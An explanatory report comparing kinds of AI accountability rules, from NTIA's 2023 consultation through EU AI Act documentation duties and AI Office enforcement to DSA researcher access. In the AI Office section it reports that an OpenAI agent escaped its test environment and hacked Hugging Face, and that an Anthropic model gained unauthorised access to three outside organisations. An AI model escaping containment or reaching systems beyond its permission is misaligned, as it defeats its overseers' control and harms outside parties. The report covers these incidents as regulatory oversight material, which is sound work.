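# Should AI accountability rules target audit inputs, access to systems, or required results?

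## The question and the arguments for each answer

AI accountability rules are laws that make companies answer for the artificial intelligence systems they build or use. Such systems rank job applicants, price insurance and choose which posts and advertisements people see. When one goes wrong, the people affected usually cannot find out why. Lawmakers have tried quite different remedies. For example, New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, while the European Union's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to document and test them. Even people who want AI companies to be accountable disagree about what the laws should require.

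In April 2023, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) put this choice to the public in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Question 30(b), one of 34, listed what regulation, "if any", could focus on: the inputs to audits, such as documentation, data management and testing; more access to AI systems for auditors and researchers; "mandating accountability measures"; or something else. Commenters could pick more than one.

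### Four kinds of rule

An *input rule* is a legal duty to keep records, manage data or run tests that audits rely on. An *access rule* is a legal duty to let auditors or researchers examine an AI system or its data.

"Mandating accountability measures" is vaguer. NTIA's examples of accountability mechanisms were certifications, audits and assessments. Read that way, the phrase means an *audit mandate*, a legal duty to undergo an audit or assessment, whatever it finds. (An audit, here and below, is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding.) But certification implies passing, and elsewhere in the same document NTIA asked whether accountability practices could have any real impact without "legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". A law that requires a company to meet a threshold is an *outcome rule*, a legal duty that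 a system achieve a measured result, such as a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups.

NTIA's list of existing laws included both New York's audit law and a 2021 Colorado statute that, in NTIA's summary, requires insurers to test their algorithms for bias and also to demonstrate nondiscriminatory results to the state's insurance division. A company that receives a damning audit report has still complied with an audit mandate, but under an outcome rule the same report is evidence of a breach.

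### One hiring tool under each rule

A hypothetical company sells a program that scores résumés, and employers interview only the applicants whose scores clear a cut-off. Over a year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 of the men and 210 of the women get through, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For women, it is 0.70.

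An input rule would require the maker to keep a file recording which past résumés it used to train the program, who decided which of those people counted as good hires, what changed in each version, and what tests it ran before release. An inspector can check that the file exists and is complete. But the maker could correctly record the 0.70 figure there every year without breaking the rule.

An access rule would require the maker to let outsiders examine its system, to an extent set by the law. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and see outputs. With it, a researcher could submit pairs of résumés identical except for the first name and compare the scores. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal parameters and calculations, which might help explain why the scores differ. The maker breaks the rule if it refuses or stalls a valid request, so the rule has no effect unless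 a researcher requests access.

An audit mandate would require the maker to find an auditor, perhaps an independent one, meaning an auditor with no financial or organisational tie to the company that could sway the finding. The maker's duty ends once the auditor has calculated and reported the 0.70. Any pressure to change the tool has to come from others, such as customers who read the report or a lawyer for the rejected women.

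An outcome rule puts direct legal pressure on a tool's maker. Suppose the law sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.80. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the tool selects 300 men, it must also select at least 240 women, or its maker is in breach. The maker can choose how to meet the requirement, which is both the rule's appeal and its weakness. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but be useless to employers.

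The outcome rule also needs data that may not exist. Nobody can compute a ratio if the applicants' sex wasn't recorded. NTIA noted that, for hiring tools, a newly deployed, custom-built tool has no track record to examine, the vendor may hold data that the employer lacks, and the vendor may have deliberately collected little data to protect privacy. Small numbers also make the ratio unstable. An employer with ten applicants of each sex who hires three men and two women has a ratio of 0.67, and hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. So a law that sets a minimum ratio has to specify how many applicants are enough for the ratio to count, and it probably also needs an input rule requiring someone to record the data.

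The four can be compared on enforceability and effectiveness. *Enforceability* is how readily an authority can detect a breach, prove it and impose a consequence. *Effectiveness* is how far a rule changes the behaviour or reduces the harm that prompted it. A rule can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a missing file is one of the easiest breaches to prove, but forcing a company to produce it may not help the rejected applicants.

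### When each kind of rule suits

Regulators of meat, chemicals and factory pollution faced a version of this choice long before AI, and the theory from those fields applies to AI fairly well. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or steps a firm must use. Performance-based rules prescribe the result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules, the paper's main focus, require a firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and often to keep records showing that it followed the plan.

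Outcome rules are performance-based regulation. Input rules are mostly management-based because they make developers examine their data and test their products, though a law that imposed one particular test on every developer would be closer to technology-based regulation. In this scheme, audits are a way to check a firm's management. Coglianese and Lazer also counted compulsory disclosure as a basic form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers notice what their firm is doing. An audit mandate that requires a published report fits that description.

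The choice among them depends on how much it costs the government to measure the result the public cares about, or a good proxy for it, and on how similar firms are to one another and from year to year. Where measurement is cheap, performance standards work and generally cost less than prescribed technology, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. Where firms are alike and their methods are stable, the government can find one good technique and require every firm to use it. Coglianese and Lazer saw the strongest argument for management-based rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ. They assumed that a firm can usually work out how to reduce a harm more cheaply than the government can. But the firm has no reason to spend money on doing so, or to share what it learns. A planning duty is meant to use the firm's knowledge and give it a reason to act.

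The part of the theory about similarity between firms weighs against a law that prescribes how to build an AI model. Developers differ widely and their methods change within months, so such a law would soon be outdated. The part about measurement gives a different answer for each harm. Anyone with the records can count how many women a hiring tool passes over. It is much harder to measure the chance that a general-purpose model will one day help someone cause a rare catastrophe, and the government would have to rely on tests whose connection to the real event is uncertain. On this reasoning, outcome rules suit the hiring tool and input rules suit the rare catastrophe. Access rules have no obvious place in the theory, which treats the difficulty of measurement as fixed, but they are useful because they make measurement easier. A harm that only the developer could measure last year may become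 one that a regulator or a university can measure too.

A lawmaker can use this analysis to identify which rules are worth considering, and Coglianese and Lazer claim no more for it than that. Real regimes also mix the types of rule. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in their process where contamination can enter, set limits at each, and keep records. It also set performance standards for E. coli and Salmonella to supplement this management-based system. The standards were not enough on their own, because inspectors test a limited number of samples and meat sometimes has to ship before the laboratory reports. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the Salmonella standard exceeded the department's powers, because it partly measured contamination already on the meat when it arrived at the plant. The maker of a hiring tool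 could make much the same objection to an impact ratio, which depends in part on who saw the employer's advertisement and decided to apply.

Management-based rules are also hard to enforce. If the law requires only "appropriate" procedures, neither the firm nor the inspector knows what counts, and a friendly inspector can be lenient. If the law specifies every procedure, firms lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Inspectors also have to understand the plans they read, but a 2002 government review cited by Coglianese and Lazer found that meat inspectors, though present in every plant, typically lacked the expertise to evaluate them.

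Their paper also contains a small model of when a firm will look for problems and when it will fix them. Planning costs the firm Cp, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only after planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on its expectation, E(M). The government can set an expected penalty P1 for not planning and another, P2, for planning and then doing nothing. If both penalties are zero, a firm plans only if E(M) is greater than Cp, and acts on its plan only if M is greater than zero.

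For the hiring tool, "planning" means testing for bias, and M is what the maker gains or loses by fixing the problems it finds. A duty to test is enough when testing looks like a waste of money beforehand but the fixes, once known, pay for themselves. Massachusetts built its Toxics Use Reduction Act on this idea, requiring firms to study how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to act on the study. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging for audit mandates, though the facilities were reporting on themselves, and "at least some" could mean one project out of twenty. When the fix would cost the firm money, a duty to test produces only a report, unless P2 is large enough to make inaction cost more than the fix. Coglianese and Lazer thought the most common situation was the worst one, in which the firm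 has no private reason to look for problems or to fix them, and the government must enforce both.

Requiring firms to act on what they find, without requiring them to look, can even backfire by discouraging them from looking. In the paper's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a saving of $1 million, so the expected payoff, E(M), is $100,000 and any study costing less is worth doing. Suppose the regulator then requires firms to carry out whatever they discover, and the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a fix that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected payoff becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, so the firm doesn't run the study. Outcome rules that rely on companies to measure voluntarily have this weakness, and the usual remedy is to make measurement compulsory too.

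### What the commenters disagreed about

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the introduction to NTIA's later report, attributes about 1,250 to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an official capacity. Of the second group, 48% were industry, 37% advocacy nonprofits and 15% academic and research bodies. Five of the institutional comments, all dated June 12, 2023, cover most of the range of opinion on question 30(b).

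One dispute was over whether procedural duties change anything. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties research group in Washington, thought that on their own they mostly do not. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) drew on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who had studied privacy law and concluded that vague rules with procedural duties let companies reinterpret the law in their own favour. Companies write risk assessments and privacy policies that shield them from liability, and compliance becomes symbolic. EPIC wanted independent third-party auditors to apply a standard based on the substance of anti-discrimination law and look for disparate impact, meaning unequal effects on different groups, whether or not anyone intended them.

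That is the closest any of the five came to an outcome rule, though EPIC did not specify a number. EPIC also asked for extensive documentation, including a description of each system's inputs and logic and yearly studies of its accuracy and bias. When NTIA asked how government could encourage good documentation, EPIC's answer began, "Require it." It objected to input rules only when they had no substantive duty behind them.

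Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, was more favorable to documentation as a starting point. Its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) called records of a model's technical characteristics and data the simplest way to begin, because trade secrecy hides most systems and published records give outsiders some initial information. But the institute worried about stopping there, because a developer who writes the records decides what goes into them and which measures to report, and those may have little to do with the harms that people outside the company care about. Similarly, a regulator that deals only with developers may end up depending on them to define and measure harm.

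So the institute asked for more than audits. It defines an audit as a check on whether a system functions as claimed, or as some standard requires, and an impact assessment as a study of what the system does to the people and places around it. It wanted assessments with public consultation and published results, plus a means of redress for people harmed. The case for this is strong where nobody yet knows what the harm is, but less strong on enforceability. An authority can easily prove that a developer filed no assessment, but it is harder to prove that the developer consulted the wrong people or listened badly.

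Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argued mainly for access in *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). They said systems need to be examined from more than one vantage point, because some faults show up before release and others only in use, and outsiders may catch things that a company's chosen examiners miss. Yet in the vast majority of cases outsiders cannot see a system's training data, its code or the objective it optimises, and often they can barely see its outputs. The researchers proposed an "inspectability API", a standing technical connection through which researchers could send queries to a system. They also proposed certifying those who use it, to address companies' worries about leaked secrets or personal data.

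The Princeton researchers' best argument for outside scrutiny came from their own research on data leakage, in which developers evaluate a model on data they also used to train it, making it look better than it is. The error affects hundreds of scientific papers across dozens of fields. A company could make the same mistake in good faith, record the inflated score, and still fully comply with a rule on audit inputs. The researchers also thought the debate about bias had crowded out the more basic question of whether a system works at all for its job. They wrote that many tools that predict how a person's life will turn out rest on unreliable science. A lottery is an extreme example of a system that passes an impact-ratio test for bias but doesn't do its job, because it picks people at random.

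The software industry objected to the cost and uniformity of requiring external audits or government approval for all AI systems. SIIA (2023), a trade association with more than 450 member companies, argued that self-assessment and greater transparency would be enough for most systems. It said that a spam filter does not need as much scrutiny as a system that affects someone's legal rights, and that uniform requirements would fall hardest on small and midsize firms. For high-risk uses, it wanted the agencies that already know each sector to choose the right measures. It cited the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they can be sold, as the most robust model. Endorsing that kind of review is a considerable concession from a trade association, and relying on agencies that know their sector fits Coglianese and Lazer's emphasis on what the regulator knows.

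SIIA also asked NTIA to define accountability in a way that excludes legal liability and redress. Under that definition, if self-assessment were the norm, a company would judge its own system by measures it had chosen and face no penalty for a bad result. Waldman's concept of symbolic compliance describes this arrangement rather well. SIIA answered that existing law on employment, lending and credit already applies to AI and provides baseline consequences.

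The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued against outcome rules in *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). It conceded that some goals, such as robustness, are easy to express in numbers, since an auditor can measure how often a system errs, but it argued that fairness is not. It described two housing authorities that use software to hand out aid to families at risk of eviction. One tries to keep the total number of evictions as low as possible, while the other gives the family at greatest risk all the help it can use, then moves on to the next until the money runs out. Suppose $10,000 remains, the family most likely to lose its home needs all of it, and five others need $2,000 each. The first authority helps five families and the second helps one. The software works flawlessly in both cases, but no formula can decide which result is fair.

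A second argument was that, under rules that judge each company separately, every company could meet its accuracy target while the labour market as a whole did worse. More than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, rely on one vendor's tools to screen résumés. The Center for Data Innovation cited 2021 work by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that hiring can get worse overall when many firms adopt the same tool, even if that tool is more accurate than what each used before. Every ranking only approximates the true order of applicants, so firms that share one all make the same mistakes instead of different ones.

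The Center's alternative was to wait for harm and then ask how the operator, the organisation that put the system to use, had behaved. Penalties would range from little or nothing for harmless accidents to severe for deliberate injury. The Center preferred existing law, with narrow rules for particular uses where a real gap appeared. The argument about fairness counts heavily against setting one number for every kind of system. It counts for less against a number that lawmakers choose for one narrow use after open debate, since legislatures exist to make choices like the one between the five families and the one. An operator trying to show that it took proper care would also need records of what it checked and when. Liability after the fact therefore depends on the same inputs that an input rule would require, but leaves the company to guess which ones it will need.

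### NTIA's answer and what became of it

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (March 2024) links the options in a chain instead of choosing one. Documentation, disclosures and access to systems make independent evaluation possible, including audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Evaluation then provides a basis for consequences through regulation, legal liability or the market. As NTIA put it, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." With the hiring tool, an auditor needs the maker's records to compute the 0.70, and a court, regulator or customer can then act on that figure. Without such consequences, the maker would have little reason to respond to the audit, even if it was accurate.

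Input rules and access rules belong to the first link of this chain, and audit mandates belong to the second. Outcome rules are harder to place. The third link provides ways to punish failure, but punishment requires a definition of failure, which NTIA largely left to future work on standards.

NTIA's eight recommendations reflect this. Three were for guidance on how to conduct audits and certify auditors, on standard disclosures (the report mentions AI "nutrition labels"), and on how liability law applies to AI. Two were for support through money, staff, datasets, computing power and research. The last three were for regulation. Federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems as needed, in some cases both before release and on a continuing basis. The government should build its capacity to deal with risks that cross sectors, perhaps with registries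 of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits. It should also require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance practices. None of the eight set a measured result for a system to reach. NTIA told policymakers that they could take up the recommendations independently, which is sensible advice to a divided Congress but fits poorly with the idea of a chain.

Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, summed up the report for journalists as a call for transparency, independent evaluation and "consequences for imposing new risks", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, objected that policy should encourage businesses to employ more AI developers and engineers instead of "hiring more auditors and lawyers". She argued for voluntary frameworks, which she thought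 would adapt faster. ITIF, the Center's parent organisation, published her statement in *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024).

NTIA could recommend these measures but had no power to impose them. In its announcement, it promised to work with companies on accountability structures and with the rest of the government on the recommendations. Several of the recommendations built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had told the government's standards institute to develop methods for testing and evaluation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the AI audit firm BABL AI, notes that the Trump administration has since taken a different direction on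 AI policy. The recommendation that would have been most demanding for companies, compulsory independent evaluation of high-risk systems, did not become a requirement. The European Union had already passed a binding law imposing duties of documentation, data management and testing, the first of NTIA's options, before Trump revoked the order.

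## Documentation, data and testing rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It follows the approach of product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a lift or a toy meets set requirements before selling it. Most of the Act's requirements for AI are input rules. The most demanding apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, and to providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

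Only the model providers have to comply so far. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus kept most of the duties, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text.

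### A credit scorer's paperwork

Suppose a small firm builds a program that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and sells it to banks. Under the Act, the firm is the provider and each bank is a deployer. The Act lists judging a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, unless the purpose is to detect fraud. Some listed systems are exempt if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, which is mainly what a credit scorer does.

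The firm trains its program on records of 400,000 past loans. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the firm's data practices to cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, and what the firm assumes they measure. The firm assumes that a missed payment means the borrower could not or would not pay, though some missed payments are bank errors. It must also identify gaps in the data. An obvious one is that a bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so the records can't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

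Article 10 also requires the firm to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take "appropriate measures" against them. Doing this can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act permits providers to process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, which eases the missing-data problem that NTIA raised about hiring tools.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's plain-language summary of the article leaves out the qualification and says the data must be free of errors. The qualification matters to anyone trying to prove a breach, because no set of 400,000 loans is free of errors.

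Article 11 requires the firm to finish a technical file before the first sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the program's purpose and version, its general logic, what it optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the origin and characteristics of the training data. The firm must also describe how it tested the program and which measures it used, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. It must give the program's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used.

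For example, the tests might show that the program wrongly marks 8% of reliable male borrowers and 13% of reliable female borrowers as bad risks. Both figures belong in the file, but Annex IV sets no limit on either figure or on the difference between them.

Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events automatically once it is in use, so that someone can later trace situations in which it posed a risk. The Act specifies which events to log only for some biometric systems. A provider must keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it must keep the logs it controls only for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a woman is refused a loan and learns a year later that other women were too, she may find that the design documents still exist but the record of the decision about her is gone, unless banking law required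 the bank to keep it.

Article 15 comes closest to an outcome rule. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness (how well it copes with errors and unusual inputs) and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act gives no figure. Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider tests the system against measures and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. The provider therefore chooses its own pass mark, but cannot adjust it to fit the test results.

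European standards bodies are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into specifications engineers can follow. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. These standards were late, which was a main reason for delaying the start date. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Commission's original proposal tied the new start date to the standards' readiness.

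### Why most providers assess themselves

Before selling the credit scorer, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For this kind of system, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which requires no outside review. The firm verifies its quality management system, examines its technical file, and confirms that it designed the program as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and enters the system in an EU database.

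The same procedure covers high-risk systems for hiring, education, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. But providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to certify products, unless they have fully applied the recognised standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through whatever assessment that product already needs, which often involves a notified body.

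Article 43 gives notified bodies no role in evaluating hiring tools, exam graders or credit scorers through external audits before deployment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists hiring, education and government services among the high-risk uses, then incorrectly describes notified bodies as responsible for such audits.

In the Act's preamble, the legislators explain that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers had experience with product safety but not with the different risks that these systems pose. The Commission can later extend outside assessment without a new law. The argument is reasonable, since a certificate from someone who doesn't understand credit scoring would be worth little and might falsely reassure people. But the limit leaves assessment to the firm with the most to gain from a pass, so internal control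 resembles what this report calls an audit mandate, without an independent auditor.

The Act is also more lenient toward existing systems. A credit-scoring system already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to start selling systems before that date and to change them as little as possible afterwards.

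### What an inspector can learn from the file

National market surveillance authorities will check high-risk systems after they go on sale. For banks, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor. Under Article 74, an authority can demand the full documentation and the data sets the provider used for training and testing. It can also get the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted the checks it can make with the documents and data or found them insufficient.

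Some breaches show up on paper, and others don't.

| Duty on the credit scorer | What the documents can show | What takes the data or the system |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Whether the firm described its sources, cleaning steps and known gaps | Whether the loans match the description, and whether test loans also appear in the training data |
| Technical file | Whether every required part is there, and whether signed test reports predate the sale | Whether the program on sale is the version the firm tested |
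| Logs | Which events the firm designed the program to record | Whether a real decision leaves a usable trace |
| Accuracy | The chosen measure, the threshold and the reported result | Whether the result holds up on new applicants |
| Robustness and security | Which faults and attacks the firm considered | Whether the program withstands them |

An input rule is strongest in the case shown in the table's second row. If the technical file doesn't exist, or the firm never signed a declaration, the authority can act without proving that anyone was harmed or even that the system is bad. It can order the firm to fix the problem and, if the firm doesn't, restrict the system or take it off the market. Fines for breaching a provider's main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

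Article 82 covers the opposite case, in which a system complies with the Act but still poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority that finds such a risk can require the provider to remove it, so a complete file does not protect the credit scorer from intervention. The authority would have to show the risk, though, and would probably need the 8% and 13% figures to do so. It is far more likely to have those figures if the firm was obliged to record them.

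National authorities may not be ready to do any of this. Member states had to name a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file on the model itself, because the model has no single purpose against which to judge its data. The file covers the model's architecture and size, how the provider trained it, where the training data came from and how they were selected, and how much computing power and energy the training took. Providers must give the file on request to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them.

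The model's provider gives a second, shorter set of documents to companies that build on the model. If the credit-scoring firm builds its next version on another company's language model, it needs to know what that model can and cannot do to complete its own file. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that such a company can complain to the Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules. This is unusual because the companies that can report a violation have a commercial interest in getting the documents.

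The public gets only a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers list the main public data sets, describe licensed and other private data in general terms, and name the internet domains from which they took the most material. Larger companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume of content. A newspaper can therefore find out whether its site was a big source but not which articles the provider used, and a small blog will probably not appear at all. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

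Article 55 places further duties on providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks.

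The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so independent experts drafted the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code describes its safety chapter as setting out state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way of meeting the same legal duties.

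The safety chapter requires more than internal control does of the credit scorer. A company that signs it must send the AI Office a report on each new model, with its risk assessment and test results, and must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. The company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. That exception is understandable in a field with few qualified testers, but companies could come to use it routinely. The company also picks the evaluators, so the AI Office learns what they found under conditions the company set.

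### How complete the documentation is

Providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to document their work under the Act, so nobody can measure how well they do it. In a review of research on AI auditing, Verma and colleagues describe existing records of development and testing as often inadequate or incomplete. As a result, auditors cannot properly validate the data or learn about irregularities in how developers processed them. Developers working on several projects at once tend to see documentation as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary. Of these views, a law can most directly change the belief that documentation is optional, by requiring it.

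The best evidence on general-purpose models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

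Scores fell partly because the 2025 edition introduced harder indicators and added companies that scored poorly. The index also measures only what companies tell the public, while most of the documentation under Article 53 goes only to the AI Office, so a company could score 14 and still have excellent unpublished documentation. But the Act does require companies to publish information about training data, and that duty had applied to new models since August 2025, which makes the low scores on training data hard to explain away.

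Researchers have studied the published summaries less systematically. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described several major developers' disclosures as vague and said the developers appeared slow to meet the requirement. As a news summary, it doesn't measure what share of the published summaries fall short. It also appeared before the Commission could fine developers for inadequate summaries.

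### The costs, and the charge that it is all paper

The main cost estimates date from 2021 and concern the Act's first draft. A study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend about €29,000 on compliance for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. This included roughly €4,400 for record-keeping, €2,800 for data work, and €10,700 for accuracy and robustness. A company without a quality management system would spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Commission's impact assessment estimated much lower costs for an average system, at €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

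The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that argued against outcome rules in its comment to NTIA, used the 17% figure to predict a €31 billion cost to the European economy over five years. The study's researchers objected that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, a small part of all AI, and only to companies that did none of this work already. Their argument was stronger. But €193,000 is a lot of money for a firm of ten people, and selling only one product doesn't reduce the cost much. No one will know the real costs until companies have to comply.

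The more important question is whether this spending achieves anything. EPIC objects that companies turn procedural duties into symbolic compliance, and the objection has some force here. The credit-scoring firm can write a polished account of its data, set itself an easy threshold, pass, and sign its own declaration. It can report the 13% figure accurately and go on rejecting the same women. Coglianese and Lazer's warning about laws that require only "appropriate" procedures also applies, because the word appears exactly where Articles 10 and 15 would otherwise set firm requirements.

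Documentation is useful mostly when something has gone wrong. Without a record, an investigator who arrives a year later has to reconstruct what the company knew, often from people with a reason to conceal it. If the law requires the record, failing to keep it is a breach that an investigator can establish in minutes. Falsifying a record is riskier for a company than accurately recording a bad result, because falsification gives the authority a second offence to pursue. Having to sign and date a test report might also discourage engineers from using tests that are obviously too easy, although I know of no study that measures this effect under the Act.

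### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The rules for general-purpose models are the first real test of that reply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents from model providers, require access to their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the same maximum applies to a provider that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

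An implementing regulation of July 2026 gives some legal force to the demand for access. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can ask for source code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can also make a provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contract they had with the provider during at least the previous twelve months. It has five years from a breach to impose a fine.

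The AI Office began by sending formal written requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models.

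During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is roughly how an input rule should work, because the authority could reject an inadequate answer and demand a better one under threat of a fine before it had proved anything about the incidents.

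However, the AI Office needs staff to read the companies' answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, or about one for each company that received a request. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The AI Office may have the opposite problem to the American meat inspectors, with enough expertise but too few staff.

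As of early December 2026, the AI Office had fined no one over the two escapes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January, while the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. A case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the AI Office could be unable to penalise either company, even with a full account of both escapes.

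## Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act

The documents that the AI Office demanded in August 2026 go to a regulator, and outsiders will see few of them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), lets outside researchers obtain data. It entered into force in November 2022 and covers online services of all sizes, but its heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services, which include TikTok, Instagram, X and Google Search, use AI to rank posts, choose advertisements and remove content. The DSA's access rule, Article 40, is therefore a real-world test of the outside scrutiny that the Princeton researchers asked NTIA for.

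### Two ways to ask

Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out two routes researchers can use to access data. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, has an outsized role because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the service shows publicly, such as posts and comments | What the company holds internally, such as ranking data and moderation records |
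| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers at a research organisation who promise to publish their results free of charge |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

On both routes, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections and fundamental rights. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can protect the data, and ask for no more of it than they need.

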